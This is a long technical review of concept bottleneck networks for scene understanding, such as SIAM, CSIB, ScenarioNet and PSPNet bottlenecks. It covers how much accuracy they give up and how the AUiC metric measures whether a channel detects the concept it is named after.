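where aᵢ is the predicted probability of attribute i and āᵢ is its label. (The paper prints this without the minus sign, and minimising that version would reward wrong answers.) If an attribute is present, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30. For an image from ScenicOrNot, the loss is the squared error (y − ȳ)², where ȳ is the average rating from volunteers. The combined loss is

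L = L_SUN + 0.1·L_SoN.

Marcos and colleagues first train the attribute part on SUN alone and then alternate between the two datasets. For a SUN image, the network predicts attributes, and the attribute loss updates the ResNet but not the templates. For a ScenicOrNot image, the network computes attribute maps and a rating, and the rating loss updates both. The attribute detectors are therefore also trained on British landscapes, but the only labels for these images are people's ratings of their beauty. Freezing the ResNet in the second stage makes the predicted ratings much less accurate.

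The ten-to-one weighting is meant to protect the attributes, but it is less one-sided than it sounds because the losses are in different units. A rating that is off by one point, about typical for SIAM, has a squared error of 1 and adds 0.1 to the combined loss. The attribute loss is also about 0.1 if the network gives the correct answer for each attribute a probability of 0.9. The two tasks may therefore influence the ResNet about equally late in training.

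### Letting attributes count together

SIAM's sum does not account for context. Marcos and colleagues give the example of a road, whose effect on a view depends on what else is there. Their 2020 model, the Contextual Semantic Interpretable Bottleneck (CSIB), puts a layer of groups between the attributes and the rating.

It uses all 102 SUN attributes. A ResNet-50 with a 1×1 convolution produces 102 maps, and the network averages each into one probability for the whole image. CSIB therefore has no templates, and farmland counts the same at the top of the picture as at the bottom. The strength of group i is

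zᵢ = a₁^Gᵢ₁ · a₂^Gᵢ₂ · … · a₁₀₂^Gᵢ₁₀₂,

where aⱼ is the probability of attribute j and Gᵢⱼ is its weight in the group. The weights of a group are never negative and add up to 1, so zᵢ is a weighted geometric mean. Marcos and colleagues call it a "soft-AND", because the group is fully on only if all of its attributes are, and a single attribute at 0 turns it off. An attribute with a weight of 0 has no effect, since any positive number to the power of 0 is 1.

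For a group of two equally weighted attributes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, the strength is √(0.9×0.2) = √0.18 ≈ 0.42. Raising the second probability to 0.9 increases the strength to √0.81 = 0.9. The next table compares this with an ordinary average, which is a linear combination like SIAM's.

| Value of the other attribute | Average when one attribute rises from 0.2 to 0.9 | Geometric mean for the same rise |
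|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.55 → 0.90 | 0.42 → 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 → 0.50 | 0.14 → 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.10 → 0.45 | 0 → 0 |

The average always goes up by 0.35. The geometric mean goes up by 0.48, by 0.16 or not at all, depending on the other attribute. A group cannot represent "road but no wires", because no weight is negative, so a higher probability can never lower the group's strength. If wires spoil the view, a separate group has to subtract from the rating.

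The rating is a constant plus the sum of wᵢzᵢ over the K groups with the largest contributions in either direction. Marcos and colleagues set the constant to 4.43, the average rating of the training images. CSIB starts with 150 groups, but a user can choose K after training to set the maximum length of the explanation. With K = 1, the model can add at most 2.29 points or subtract at most 2.14, so all its ratings lie between 2.29 and 6.72. It also does badly on average landscapes, because the single group it uses must move the rating away from the average. Accuracy stops improving at about K = 5.

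### Getting the groups started

A random set of attributes rarely occurs together, so the soft-AND would give random groups values near zero, and the network would have almost nothing to learn from. Marcos and colleagues therefore prepare the groups before they introduce any ratings. They freeze the ResNet and adjust the group weights using 100 images at a time. They aim for every group to be strongly active in at least one image, every image to have at least one strongly active group, and no group to be active in all images. Any two groups should also respond to different images, and any two images should activate different groups.

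Joint training then weights the rating loss by 0.1, as in SIAM. Marcos and colleagues compute the rating for K from 1 to 8 and for all 150 groups, and average the nine losses. They include all 150 because the wᵢ start at zero, and a group that never ranked among the top few would otherwise never be trained. After each step, they also adjust the weights within each group to be non-negative and add up to 1. This tends to set many of them to exactly zero, which keeps the groups small.

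### What the groups contain

Only nine of the 150 groups had a noticeable effect on the rating, and they use 27 of the 102 attributes. Marcos and colleagues list the nine groups in the supplement to the 2020 paper, with the number of points each adds when fully on.

| Attributes in the group | Points |
|---|---|
| Climbing, natural, rugged scene | +2.29 |
| Vacationing or touring, climbing, diving, swimming, warm, natural | +1.21 |
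| Climbing, rock or stone, ice, snow, natural, rugged scene | +0.86 |
| Climbing, ice, snow, cold | +0.52 |
| Diving, swimming, bathing, waves or surf, ocean | +0.50 |
| Constructing or building, wire, metal, rusty, man-made | −0.62 |
| Driving, transporting things or people, asphalt, glossy, matte | −0.84 |
| Shingles, brick, natural light, man-made | −0.98 |
| Metal, natural light, man-made | −2.14 |

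The whole model is now short enough to read, which was the main purpose. Marcos and colleagues point out that an attribute's effect depends on context, since "diving" and "swimming" add more to the score alongside "climbing" and "natural" than alongside "ocean" and "waves". If the three attributes of the top group had equal weights, an image with 0.9 for "climbing" and "natural" but 0.1 for "rugged scene" would gain about 1.0 point from that group. Raising "rugged scene" to 0.9 would double the gain.

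But no attribute in the table appears in both a positive and a negative group, so fourteen only raise the rating and thirteen only lower it, whatever else is in the picture. The other attributes affect how much "metal" lowers the rating, but they never make it raise the rating. The argument about the road suggested that an attribute could be good in one setting and bad in another, which CSIB could have learned by putting the same attribute into groups of opposite sign. This was apparently unnecessary on this task, which may be why CSIB's accuracy is close to that of SIAM's plain sum. CSIB's clear advantage is that it explains a rating with far fewer attributes than SIAM.

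The groups also differ from Daniels and Metaxas's scenarios, although both are sets of things that occur together. A scenario is itself the concept in the bottleneck, so its meaning depends on how the factorisation grouped the objects. CSIB's bottleneck consists of single attributes with their own labels, and the attributes are grouped afterwards. A strange group therefore affects how an attribute such as "metal" is used, but not what it is supposed to mean.

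Tuia's laboratory has since used groups without a fixed list of concepts. EPFL's *Interpretable environmental AI* describes ScaleProtoSeg, a 2025 segmentation network that uses prototypes, as *This Looks Like That* did for birds, and arranges them in groups. For cars, the groups correspond to the bottom, main body and upper part.

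## What accuracy the bottlenecks gave up

The accuracy cost of a bottleneck is a difference between two networks, so it depends on the choice of the second one. Inserting a bottleneck reduces the number of channels, makes the remaining channels match named concepts and gives the downstream layers another round of training. Three baselines help to separate these effects:

- The published host network shows what a user would lose by switching to the bottleneck version.
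- The host after equal further training shows what the bottleneck costs apart from the extra training.
- A width-matched baseline has equally few channels but no concepts imposed on them, so it shows what the names cost apart from the narrowness.

None of the early studies made all three comparisons. Losch and colleagues compared their 2019 networks with the published host and with a host they had trained further. Daniels and Metaxas compared theirs with an ordinary network and a width-matched one. Marcos and colleagues used only an ordinary network trained on the beauty ratings for comparison.

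### Street scenes in 2019

The table gives the results of Losch and colleagues for PSPNet with 70 concepts on Cityscapes.

| Network | mIoU | Change from published host | Change from longer-trained host | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published PSPNet | 78.5 | – | +2.3 | 95.2 |
| PSPNet, 10,000 more steps | 76.2 | −2.3 | – | 95.6 |
| Bottleneck after block 1 | 74.4 | −4.1 | −1.8 | 95.5 |
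| Bottleneck after block 2 | 74.7 | −3.8 | −1.5 | 95.5 |
| Bottleneck after block 3 | 73.1 | −5.4 | −3.1 | 95.1 |
| Bottleneck after block 4 | 76.2 | −2.3 | 0.0 | 95.5 |
| Bottleneck after the pyramid | 72.8 | −5.7 | −3.4 | 94.7 |
| Bottleneck in penultimate position | 65.1 | −13.4 | −11.1 | 94.3 |

The best bottleneck, after block 4, scores 2.3 points below the published PSPNet but no lower than the host network trained for longer. The longer-trained host is the better baseline for judging whether 70 concepts hold enough information, though it is an odd one because the extra training made it worse. Losch and colleagues had to use smaller image crops than the original PSPNet (651 pixels wide instead of 713) and left out its additional training loss. Some of the 2.3-point drop may therefore come from these changes rather than from the longer training. Whatever the cause, someone who replaces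 the published network with the bottlenecked one loses 2.3 points.

The accuracy loss does not rise steadily with depth. After blocks 1 and 2, the 70 channels are hardly a bottleneck, and most of the network comes after them and can adapt. After the pyramid, only two convolutions remain to make up for information missing from the concepts. The differences among the first three positions are too small to interpret, since each result comes from one network.

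In the penultimate position, the loss of 11 points against the longer-trained host must come mainly from using the 70 channels for things like brick and car wheels, with detectors that could not adapt to the street scenes. The small number of channels cannot be the problem. The host's last layer computes 19 class scores as weighted sums of 512 channels, so a layer of just 19 channels could hold those scores and copy them to the output. Seventy unconstrained channels would therefore be more than enough to reproduce the host exactly.

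### Why pixel accuracy hardly changed

Pixel accuracy stays between 94.3% and 95.5% in all six bottleneck positions, and in three it is higher than in the published host. Losch and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which favours pixel accuracy over mIoU. When they trained the host for longer without a bottleneck, it gained 0.4 points of pixel accuracy and lost 2.3 points of mIoU, which supports their explanation.

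That explains the results well for the network with the bottleneck after block 4, whose scores are almost the same as those of the longer-trained host. It does not explain the results for the penultimate position, where both measures are lower than in the longer-trained host. The loss there is probably concentrated in classes that cover few pixels, because mIoU falls by 11.1 points while pixel accuracy falls by only 1.3. Across 19 classes, the mIoU loss adds up to 211 points of intersection over union, as much as missing two classes completely. The smaller drop in pixel accuracy still raises the share of wrong pixels from 4.4% to 5.7%, an increase of about 30%.

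### From 377 concepts to six

Losch and colleagues also varied the number of concepts in the bottleneck after the pyramid. They chose each smaller set by hand, keeping the concepts that seemed most important for street scenes.

| Concepts | mIoU | Change from longer-trained host | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 377 | 76.4 | +0.2 | 95.7 |
| 162 | 76.0 | −0.2 | 95.7 |
| 70 | 72.8 | −3.4 | 94.3 |
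| 36 | 65.1 | −11.1 | 93.3 |
| 6 | 26.0 | −50.2 | 82.1 |

(For the 70-concept network, the paper gives a pixel accuracy of 94.3% here and 94.7% in the comparison of positions, with the same mIoU.)

With all 377 concepts, the network slightly outperforms the longer-trained host but is still 2.1 points below the published host. Reducing the number of concepts to 36 has fairly little effect on pixel accuracy but lowers mIoU by 11 points. Losch and colleagues' conclusion that performance is fairly robust to the number of concepts therefore holds for pixel accuracy but not for mIoU.

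When Losch and colleagues cut the list from 162 concepts to 70, it became easier to read, but accuracy fell by 3.2 points, even though they removed concepts that seemed irrelevant, such as those related to animals, which are not among the Cityscapes classes. Either some of the removed channels were useful for reasons their names do not suggest, or the network benefits from having more channels.

### The 2021 rerun

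In 2021, Losch and colleagues repeated the experiment with hosts they had trained themselves with 200 passes through the finely labelled Cityscapes images. The second host, MS-OCRNet, combines predictions made at several image scales. The scores are mIoU.

| Position of the 70 concepts | PSPNet | MS-OCRNet |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| After block 3 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| After block 4 | 77.4 | 77.8 |
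| After block 5 | – | 77.3 |
| After the pyramid | 74.7 | – |

PSPNet again does best with the bottleneck after block 4, where it now loses only 0.2 points. In MS-OCRNet, the accuracy loss grows from 1.4 to 2.3 points as the bottleneck moves deeper. A later position is therefore not always better, so a designer would have to try several for each host network.

The new PSPNet baseline is close to the official score of 78.4. MS-OCRNet's best published score, 85.1, is much higher than the baseline here, but that version was trained on more images, including the validation set. Losch and colleagues kept the simpler training so that they could compare the two host networks. Their results show that the bottleneck lowers accuracy only slightly in a good network, but leave open whether this also holds for the best one.

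This time, no host was trained further to serve as a baseline, although the downstream layers of the bottleneck networks had 60 more passes through the data at a lower learning rate. Further training lowered the host's mIoU in 2019 but might have raised it under the new settings, in which case the true loss of accuracy would be larger than the table shows.

When Losch and colleagues reduced the number of images per training step from 16 to 4 to save time in another experiment, the score of PSPNet without a bottleneck fell from 77.6 to 76.2. That 1.4-point drop came from an ordinary training choice, so a gap of 0.2 points is too small to interpret, and even the 1.2 points lost after block 3 are within the range of such a choice. The 2.9 points lost after the pyramid are harder to dismiss. The bottleneck's narrowness is probably not the reason for that loss, because an unsupervised bottleneck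 with only 40 active channels, none tied to a concept in advance, scored 77.5 in the same position.

### Scene classes

Daniels and Metaxas compared ScenarioNet with the VGG-16 network they built it from and with many other classifiers. The table shows the percentage of test images that the most relevant ones classified correctly. Where a row has three channel counts, they refer to the three datasets in order.

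| Classifier | Channels | SUN RGB-D | ADE20K | MIT Indoor 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 53.1 | 80.9 | 79.2 |
| ScenarioNet | 25 / 70 / 70 | 52.0 | 79.4 | 72.5 |
| Width-matched VGG-16 | 25 / 70 / 70 | 45.8 | 78.7 | 72.2 |
| VGG-16 with average pooling | 512 | 48.6 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| Individual objects | 55 / 193 / 166 | 48.3 | 72.6 | 61.9 |
| SUN attributes | 102 | 42.9 | 70.5 | 65.5 |

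Daniels and Metaxas summarise the accuracy loss as "about 1-2%". That fits SUN RGB-D and ADE20K, where ScenarioNet is 1.1 and 1.5 points behind VGG-16, but on MIT Indoor 67 it is 6.7 points behind. They attribute the larger gap to that dataset's sparse and noisy object labels.

Poor labels may well have lowered accuracy, but they are unlikely to explain the whole loss. The width-matched network needed no object labels and learned from the full training set, yet it did no better than ScenarioNet. The version with average pooling and 512 channels lost only 1.3 points. So something about reducing the layer to 70 channels seems to lower accuracy on this dataset, whether or not the channels are named.

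On SUN RGB-D, ScenarioNet is 6.2 points more accurate than the width-matched network. Daniels and Metaxas suggest that requiring the channels to have a high-level meaning helped ScenarioNet avoid poor solutions during training. But ScenarioNet was also trained on object labels, and the width-matched network was not, so the comparison does not show that naming the channels by itself improves accuracy. A fairer baseline would have used the same labels for an additional training task, without making the scene classifier depend on them. The width-matched network also seems to have trained badly, since 25 channels are in principle enough to carry the scores of 15 scene classes.

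The test sets are small enough for chance to matter. They contain 1,500 images for SUN RGB-D, 775 for ADE20K and 1,340 for MIT Indoor 67. If two networks made their errors independently, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies would be

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies and n is the number of images. For ScenarioNet and VGG-16, this gives 1.8, 2.0 and 1.6 points, so differences of less than about 3 to 4 points could be due to the choice of test images. (The real margin is probably narrower, because both networks tend to fail on the same difficult images.) By this rough standard, ScenarioNet's loss on MIT Indoor 67 and its advantage over the width-matched network on SUN RGB-D are real, and its other differences from these two networks are not clear.

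The comparison with attributes is less informative. Daniels and Metaxas trained a logistic regression on the 102 SUN attributes, which scored 7 to 9 points below ScenarioNet, but they do not explain how they computed the attribute values for each image. They treat attributes as a method from before convolutional networks, so the detectors may have been weak, and the result does not show that object groups are better concepts than attributes. The comparison with individual objects is a little more informative, because those detectors also came from a VGG-16. ScenarioNet outperformed them with fewer channels, but Daniels and Metaxas say this is partly because they trained ScenarioNet on objects and scenes together.

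### Landscape ratings

For a landscape rating, the narrow layer need not reduce accuracy, because the output is a single number that one unconstrained channel could carry. Any loss must therefore come from the attributes, the simple formula that combines them, or the training.

Marcos and colleagues compared SIAM with a ResNet-50 that predicts the rating directly, using 30,000 test images. SIAM's root mean square error was 1.01, 2.3% higher than the ResNet's 0.987, and its Kendall's τ was 0.607, against 0.640. Ignoring ties, SIAM orders about 80% of pairs correctly and the ResNet about 82%. This is a small loss of accuracy for a model whose final step fits on a page, but keeping it small depends on joint training. With the attribute detectors frozen, the error was 25% higher than the ResNet's.

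The accuracy lost by CSIB, the 2020 model with groups of attributes, depends on how many groups the user allows in an explanation. Marcos and colleagues tested it on ScenicOrNot images held out from training.

| Model | Root mean square error | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.940 | 0.645 |
| CSIB, 1 group | 1.111 | 0.580 |
| CSIB, 2 groups | 1.037 | 0.603 |
| CSIB, 5 groups | 1.018 | 0.609 |
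| CSIB, 7 groups | 1.019 | 0.609 |

Marcos and colleagues describe CSIB's drop in accuracy as small and comparable to SIAM's. That is right for τ, which falls by 0.036 in CSIB with five groups and by 0.033 in SIAM, but less accurate for the error, which rises by 8.3% in CSIB and 2.3% in SIAM. The two bottleneck models have about the same error, but the ordinary network had improved by the time of CSIB, perhaps because it had 180,000 training images instead of 150,000. The bottleneck models did not benefit in the same way, as one would expect if the fixed list of attributes had begun to limit their accuracy.

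### The Flickr test

Marcos and colleagues then applied CSIB and the ResNet to 1.7 million outdoor photographs of Great Britain from Flickr. Nobody had rated these pictures, so the researchers could not check individual predictions. Instead, they divided the country into a grid, averaged each model's predictions within each cell and compared these averages with the average ScenicOrNot rating there.

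| Grid | τ, ResNet-50 | τ, CSIB | Error, ResNet-50 | Error, CSIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 × 5,000 | 0.399 | 0.391 | 1.528 | 1.497 |
| 500 × 500 | 0.384 | 0.382 | 1.213 | 1.166 |
| 50 × 50 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.749 | 0.679 |

The two models are nearly equal. Marcos and colleagues suggest that the ResNet's advantage on ScenicOrNot may be partly due to overfitting, and that the bottleneck reduces the network's capacity to overfit without making it generalise worse.

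The evidence for overfitting is weak. An overfitted network normally does well on its training images and worse on new ones, but the ResNet outperformed CSIB on images that neither model had seen in training. The ResNet might still have learned peculiarities of ScenicOrNot that do not carry over to Flickr. If so, it would probably rank places less well than CSIB on the Flickr photographs, but it ranks them slightly better on all three grids.

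CSIB does have the lower error, but this could have a less interesting cause. Marcos and colleagues note that its predictions for extreme landscapes are biased towards the average. Suppose that a model's prediction differs from the average rating by t + e, where t is the true difference and e is independent noise with the same variance, σ². The mean squared error is then σ². Moving every prediction halfway towards the average reduces it to

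¼σ² + ¼σ² = ½σ²,

where the first part comes from understating the true differences and the second from the remaining noise. The root mean square error falls by 29%, but the ranking stays exactly the same. A cautious model can therefore have a lower error on noisy data without knowing more about landscapes.

The test is also noisy, since it compares Flickr photographs of a place with other people's ratings of different photographs. Such noise tends to hide differences between models. The results suggest that CSIB is good enough to map scenic beauty, a realistic use for it. Testing the claim about overfitting would require ratings for a sample of the Flickr images themselves.

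### Liveability from aerial images

Marcos and Tuia later worked with Levering on a similar problem in *Liveability from Above* (2021), which uses overhead images to predict how pleasant a neighbourhood is to live in. Adding a list of housing factors as an intermediate task made the predictions of building quality scores substantially worse. They concluded that the unconstrained network had relied on visual cues unrelated to the housing factors, and that these factors are hard to predict from above, where the fronts of buildings aren't visible.

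*Predicting the liveability of Dutch cities with aerial images* (Levering, Marcos and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result than the previous attempt. Its semantic bottleneck predicted scores for several domains, then computed liveability from them, and did as well as a network trained only on liveability. The accompanying dataset, *Liveability from aerial images*, covers 51,781 squares of 100 by 100 metres in 13 Dutch built-up areas.

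The two results probably differ in large part because of the concepts used. A housing factor may be invisible in an aerial image, whereas a domain score is already a partial assessment of the neighbourhood. Losch and colleagues had deliberately avoided concepts so close to the output. That closeness may explain both why the domain scores lost little accuracy and why they give a less detailed explanation than a list of visible things would.

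### Places365 and segmentation in 2025

The original street-scene, scene and landscape studies report one result per network, without repeated training runs or error bars. Some later work has better statistics, but the choice of baseline still matters as much as in 2019.

*Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) builds a bottleneck for Places365, a large collection of scene photographs, without human concept labels. A language model proposes concepts for the scene classes. CLIP, a network that measures how well a text fits an image, then rates each concept at 49 locations in every training image, with a red circle drawn around the location being rated. A 1×1 convolution learns to reproduce these ratings from the channels of a ResNet-50. The model pools each concept map to one number and classifies the scene by weighted sums of these numbers.

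The final layer can be full or sparse. In a sparse layer, most weights are zero, so each class depends on few concepts and the explanation is short. These are the accuracies on Places365, in percent:

| Final layer | ResNet-50 | Earlier label-free bottleneck | Spatial bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 38.5 | 43.7 | 46.7 |
| Full | 48.6 | – | 49.4 |

Benou and Riklin Raviv compare models with the same type of final layer, and theirs outperforms the ResNet-50 in both rows. But few people would use a ResNet-50 with a sparse final layer, because its channels have no names and a short list of them explains little. Replacing the ordinary network with the readable version lowers accuracy from 48.6% to 46.7%.

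The result with the full final layer is weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by using named concepts. The model has 2,544 concepts for Places365, more than the ResNet-50's 2,048 final channels. If the model pools by averaging, every step after the ResNet is a weighted sum, so a full final layer can in principle undo the translation into concepts and reproduce the ordinary classifier, even if the concept names are wrong. On bird species, where the model has only 370 concepts, it was 0.5 points less accurate than the ordinary network.

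The 2021 street-scene results still seem to be the most recent direct comparison between a segmentation network with named channels and the same network without them. Benou and Riklin Raviv report segmentation scores, but for outlining the main object in 4,276 ImageNet pictures. Outlines made from their concept maps reached an mIoU of 58.3, against 55.8 for the best of six other heatmap methods. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports 60.2 on a similar test, against 57.1 for an earlier method. These scores measure how well a map locates an object, not how much accuracy a segmentation network loses when it has to work through concepts.

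### What counts as a small cost in 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether bottlenecks normally reduce accuracy. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that the design often does. It proposes training the final step to imitate an opaque network, because the usual remedy of adding unnamed channels weakens the explanation. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports bottlenecks that match the accuracy of their opaque teachers on six datasets without human concept labels.

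The loss of accuracy varies widely between methods. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) compares several bottlenecks with a linear classifier that uses no concepts. On Pascal-Part, a dataset of objects with labelled parts, four of the methods are between 0.7 and 4.0 points behind the linear classifier's 95.1%, with error margins of at most 0.4. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds, two of the same methods are slightly ahead of the linear classifier's 78.8% and another reaches only 19.8%.

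Alshami and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy depends heavily on what the concept channels are allowed to contain. They trained six kinds of concept bottleneck three times each and compared them with an ordinary ResNet-50. Three are "soft", meaning their concept values are continuous, as in the networks of 2018 and 2019. The other three are "hard" and pass on only whether a concept is present. The table shows accuracy in percent.

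| Dataset | ResNet-50 | Soft bottlenecks | Hard bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB) | 73 | 70–74 | 72–73 |
| Pascal-Part | 89 | 80–83 | 52–70 |
| PartImageNet | 77 | 71–75 | 9–10 |

PartImageNet has 40 part concepts for 158 classes, and many animals have the same parts. Alshami and colleagues trained a classifier on the true concept labels, and it was right only about 12% of the time. The very low accuracy of the hard bottlenecks is therefore close to the best possible with these concepts. The soft bottlenecks score only 2 to 6 points below the ResNet-50, but they could not do so well if their channels encoded only whether each of the 40 parts was present.

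The street-scene networks may have depended on continuous values in a similar way. When Losch and colleagues converted the raw scores after the pyramid into probabilities, mIoU fell from 74.7 to 43.0. Probabilities are still continuous, so this restriction is milder than a hard bottleneck, but it reduced accuracy far more than inserting the bottleneck had.

Even on the bird species dataset CUB, a bottleneck that matches an ordinary network is probably using a good deal of information that the annotated concepts do not contain. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the true concept annotations of individual images reach only about 37% accuracy, while the bottlenecks reach 70% or more. Noisy annotations may explain some of this gap, since a detector that has learned from thousands of images can be more consistent than a single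 annotator.

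## Whether a channel detects what it is named after

Engineers name each channel in a supervised bottleneck before training it, so a channel trained on pixels labelled "wheel" is called the wheel channel even if it detects wheels poorly. Losch (2024), in *Improving Trustworthiness of Deep Learning via Inspectable and Robust Representations*, proposes that a wheel channel should have high values on wheel pixels and low values elsewhere. A channel's alignment is how closely it meets this criterion.

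A channel's alignment with its concept also differs from its usefulness to the task. A "rubber" channel that responded to every dark patch near the ground might help a network find cars, while a perfect "eyebrow" channel would probably help very little. Bau and colleagues concluded from their experiment with rotated layers that researchers must measure interpretability separately from discriminative power. High segmentation accuracy therefore doesn't show that the channels have the right names. In 2019, Losch and colleagues reported their networks' accuracy but not how well any of the 70 channels found its concept. They introduced a score for that in later workshop and journal versions.

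### Problems with the earlier test

Network Dissection labels a channel with a concept only if the channel's most active 0.5% of locations overlap the concept with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.04. To test whether people agreed with these labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images with a channel's most active regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of those regions. For interpretable channels in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

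Losch and colleagues had three objections to using this test for bottlenecks. One was that a layer could score perfectly even if its channels barely overlapped their concepts.

They also objected to the fixed share of 0.5%, which does not suit every kind of channel. Suppose a channel outputs only 0 or 1, and outputs 1 at a tenth of all locations. The threshold is then 1, and the test marks nothing because no value exceeds it. In one bottleneck with 25 channels of this kind, Network Dissection matched 4 to a concept, while the new method matched 20.

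The fixed share also limits which concepts a channel can match. If a channel marks 0.5% of the pixels and its concept covers 20%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.5/20 = 0.025, even if every marked pixel is correct. A channel can pass only if its concept covers between 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels. The exact limits vary because Bau and colleagues use only images with labels of the relevant category. A perfect road detector would therefore probably fail on street scenes.

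The third objection was that plain IoU penalises small concepts too heavily. If a label covers two pixels and the channel marks one of them and one wrong pixel, the IoU is only 1/3. A single wrong pixel would hardly matter for a large object.

### The area under the inspectability curve

The replacement is the Area under inspectability Curve, or AUiC. Losch and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

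1. Turn a channel's activation map into a mask by marking every location above a threshold.
2. Compare the mask with the labels for a concept, and choose the threshold that gives the best match.
3. Repeat this for every concept in the dataset, and keep the best match as the channel's score.
4. For each cut-off from 0.5 to 1, find the share of channels whose score reaches it. The AUiC is twice the area under the resulting curve.

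The measure of a match is balanced IoU. If M is the mask, L is the labelled area, and M′ and L′ are everything outside them, then

balanced IoU = ½ · ( Σ|M∩L| / Σ|M∪L| + Σ|M′∩L′| / Σ|M′∪L′| ),

where each sum runs over all images. Adding up the pixels before dividing means that false alarms in images without the concept also count.

The area in the last step reduces to an average. A channel with a score of s counts at every cut-off from 0.5 to s and at none above, so it contributes s − 0.5 to the total before division by the number of channels, K. Thus

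AUiC = (1/K) · Σₖ 2(sₖ − 0.5),

with any score below 0.5 counted as 0.5. For four channels with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5, the terms are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the AUiC is 0.9/4 = 0.225. One channel at 0.95 and three at 0.5 would give the same result, so the AUiC does not distinguish a few good detectors from many mediocre ones.

Starting at 0.5 makes sense because a channel that marks nothing can score almost that high. If a concept covers 0.1% of the pixels, an empty mask has a plain IoU of 0 for the concept but an IoU of 0.999 for the area outside it, and averaging the two gives a balanced IoU of 0.4995.

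Losch and colleagues wanted a measure that does not depend on the size of the concept, but balanced IoU seems to overcorrect. Suppose a channel finds half of a concept and makes no false alarms. If the concept covers 0.1% of the pixels, the balanced IoU is 0.75 and the channel adds 0.50 to the sum. If it covers 30%, the balanced IoU is 0.66 and the channel adds only 0.32.

For a supervised bottleneck, the more serious limitation is in step 3, where the score uses whichever concept fits the channel best, even if the channel is named after a different one. A "hair" channel that detected feet perfectly would get the maximum score.

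### What a match of 0.55 means

Losch and colleagues printed the best matches for four channels of the PSPNet bottleneck after the pyramid, measured on Broden.

| Trained concept | Best matches by balanced IoU | Best matches by plain IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Hair | person 0.57, hair 0.55 | torso 0.07, painted 0.06 |
| Lamp shade | shade 0.58, lamp 0.53 | painted 0.07, brown 0.06 |
| Foot | person 0.53, foot 0.53 | torso 0.07, black 0.05 |
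| Wood | wood 0.53, floor 0.52 | brown 0.07, painted 0.07 |

They present this as evidence that balanced IoU finds the right concepts, while plain IoU favours large ones. "Painted" covers 1,087.5 pixels per image on average, while "hair" covers only 93.8. The new matches are clearly more sensible, but the hair channel still matches "person" better than "hair". It may be responding to heads or whole people, in which case a high value is better evidence of a person than of hair.

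The scores are also low. The second half of balanced IoU cannot exceed 1, so a balanced IoU of 0.55 means the plain IoU is at least 2×0.55 − 1 = 0.10. For a concept as small as hair, the second half is probably close to 1 and the plain IoU not much above 0.10. If the channel marked 94 pixels in an image with 94 pixels of hair, an IoU of 0.10 would mean that only about 17 of the marked pixels were hair. If it marked all the hair, it would also mark about nine times as many pixels that weren't hair. For "wood" and "foot", the minimum plain IoU is 0.06.

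The table is also inconsistent with this calculation. Hair should have a plain IoU of at least 0.10, which would rank it above torso at 0.07, but it does not appear among the channel's best matches by plain IoU. "Person" at 0.57 and "shade" at 0.58 imply plain IoUs of at least 0.14 and 0.16, so they should also have ranked above torso. Rounding cannot explain differences this large, so the two columns must come from different calculations, perhaps with different thresholds or with averages over individual images. This discrepancy may account for some of the improvement that Losch and colleagues attribute to balancing.

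Similar mismatches appeared on street scenes, in the bottleneck after block 5 of MS-OCRNet. The channels for "eye" and "ear" matched "head", which is reasonable because the street images had no labels for eyes or ears. But the "arm" channel matched "torso", even though arms were labeled.

### How much supervision helped

Losch and colleagues measured alignment on three sets of labels: the 19 Cityscapes classes, 729 concepts from Broden, and Cityscapes-Parts, their own set of 100 street images with 40 labels such as "vehicle/wheel" and "building/window". On Broden, the supervised bottlenecks in late layers raised the AUiC from under 0.05 to as much as 0.2. The supervised bottlenecks were better aligned than the host's own layers on all three sets and at every position.

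This is at least a fourfold improvement, but from a very low starting point. An AUiC of 0.2 means an average balanced IoU of about 0.6, or a plain IoU of roughly 0.2 for small concepts. The typical channel is therefore much easier to interpret than before, but it still outlines its best-matching concept poorly.

The AUiC is an average, so the comparison is between typical channels. The host's layer after the pyramid has 4,096 channels and could contain more good detectors than the 70-channel bottleneck while still scoring lower. The average is probably the right measure for someone who has to interpret the whole layer, since a good detector is of little use among thousands of channels with no recognisable meaning.

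Broden is also a favourable test for these detectors because they were trained on Broden+, which shares many of its images. Street scenes are a more important test because the network operates on them. In the workshop version, Losch and colleagues reported that supervised bottlenecks raised the AUiC on street-scene parts from under 0.1 to over 0.3, but they had only 11 coarsely labelled images. The later set of 100 images is better, with 37 of its 40 concepts each appearing in more than ten images.

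Losch and colleagues also coloured each location in a street image according to which of the 20 best-aligned channels was strongest there. With the bottleneck after block 5 of MS-OCRNet, separate colours marked car wheels, bicycle wheels, car windows, legs and torsos. With the bottleneck after block 4, the picture was only slightly more coherent than the original network's. The best-aligned channels seem to detect parts of objects, but these pictures leave out the other 50 channels.

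### Matches that depend on the threshold

The AUiC uses the best threshold for each channel, but the downstream layers receive the raw values. Losch and colleagues therefore added a stability measure to test whether the match holds at other thresholds. They keep each channel's best concept, average its balanced IoU over all thresholds, and recompute the AUiC from these averages. Stability is the recomputed AUiC divided by the original.

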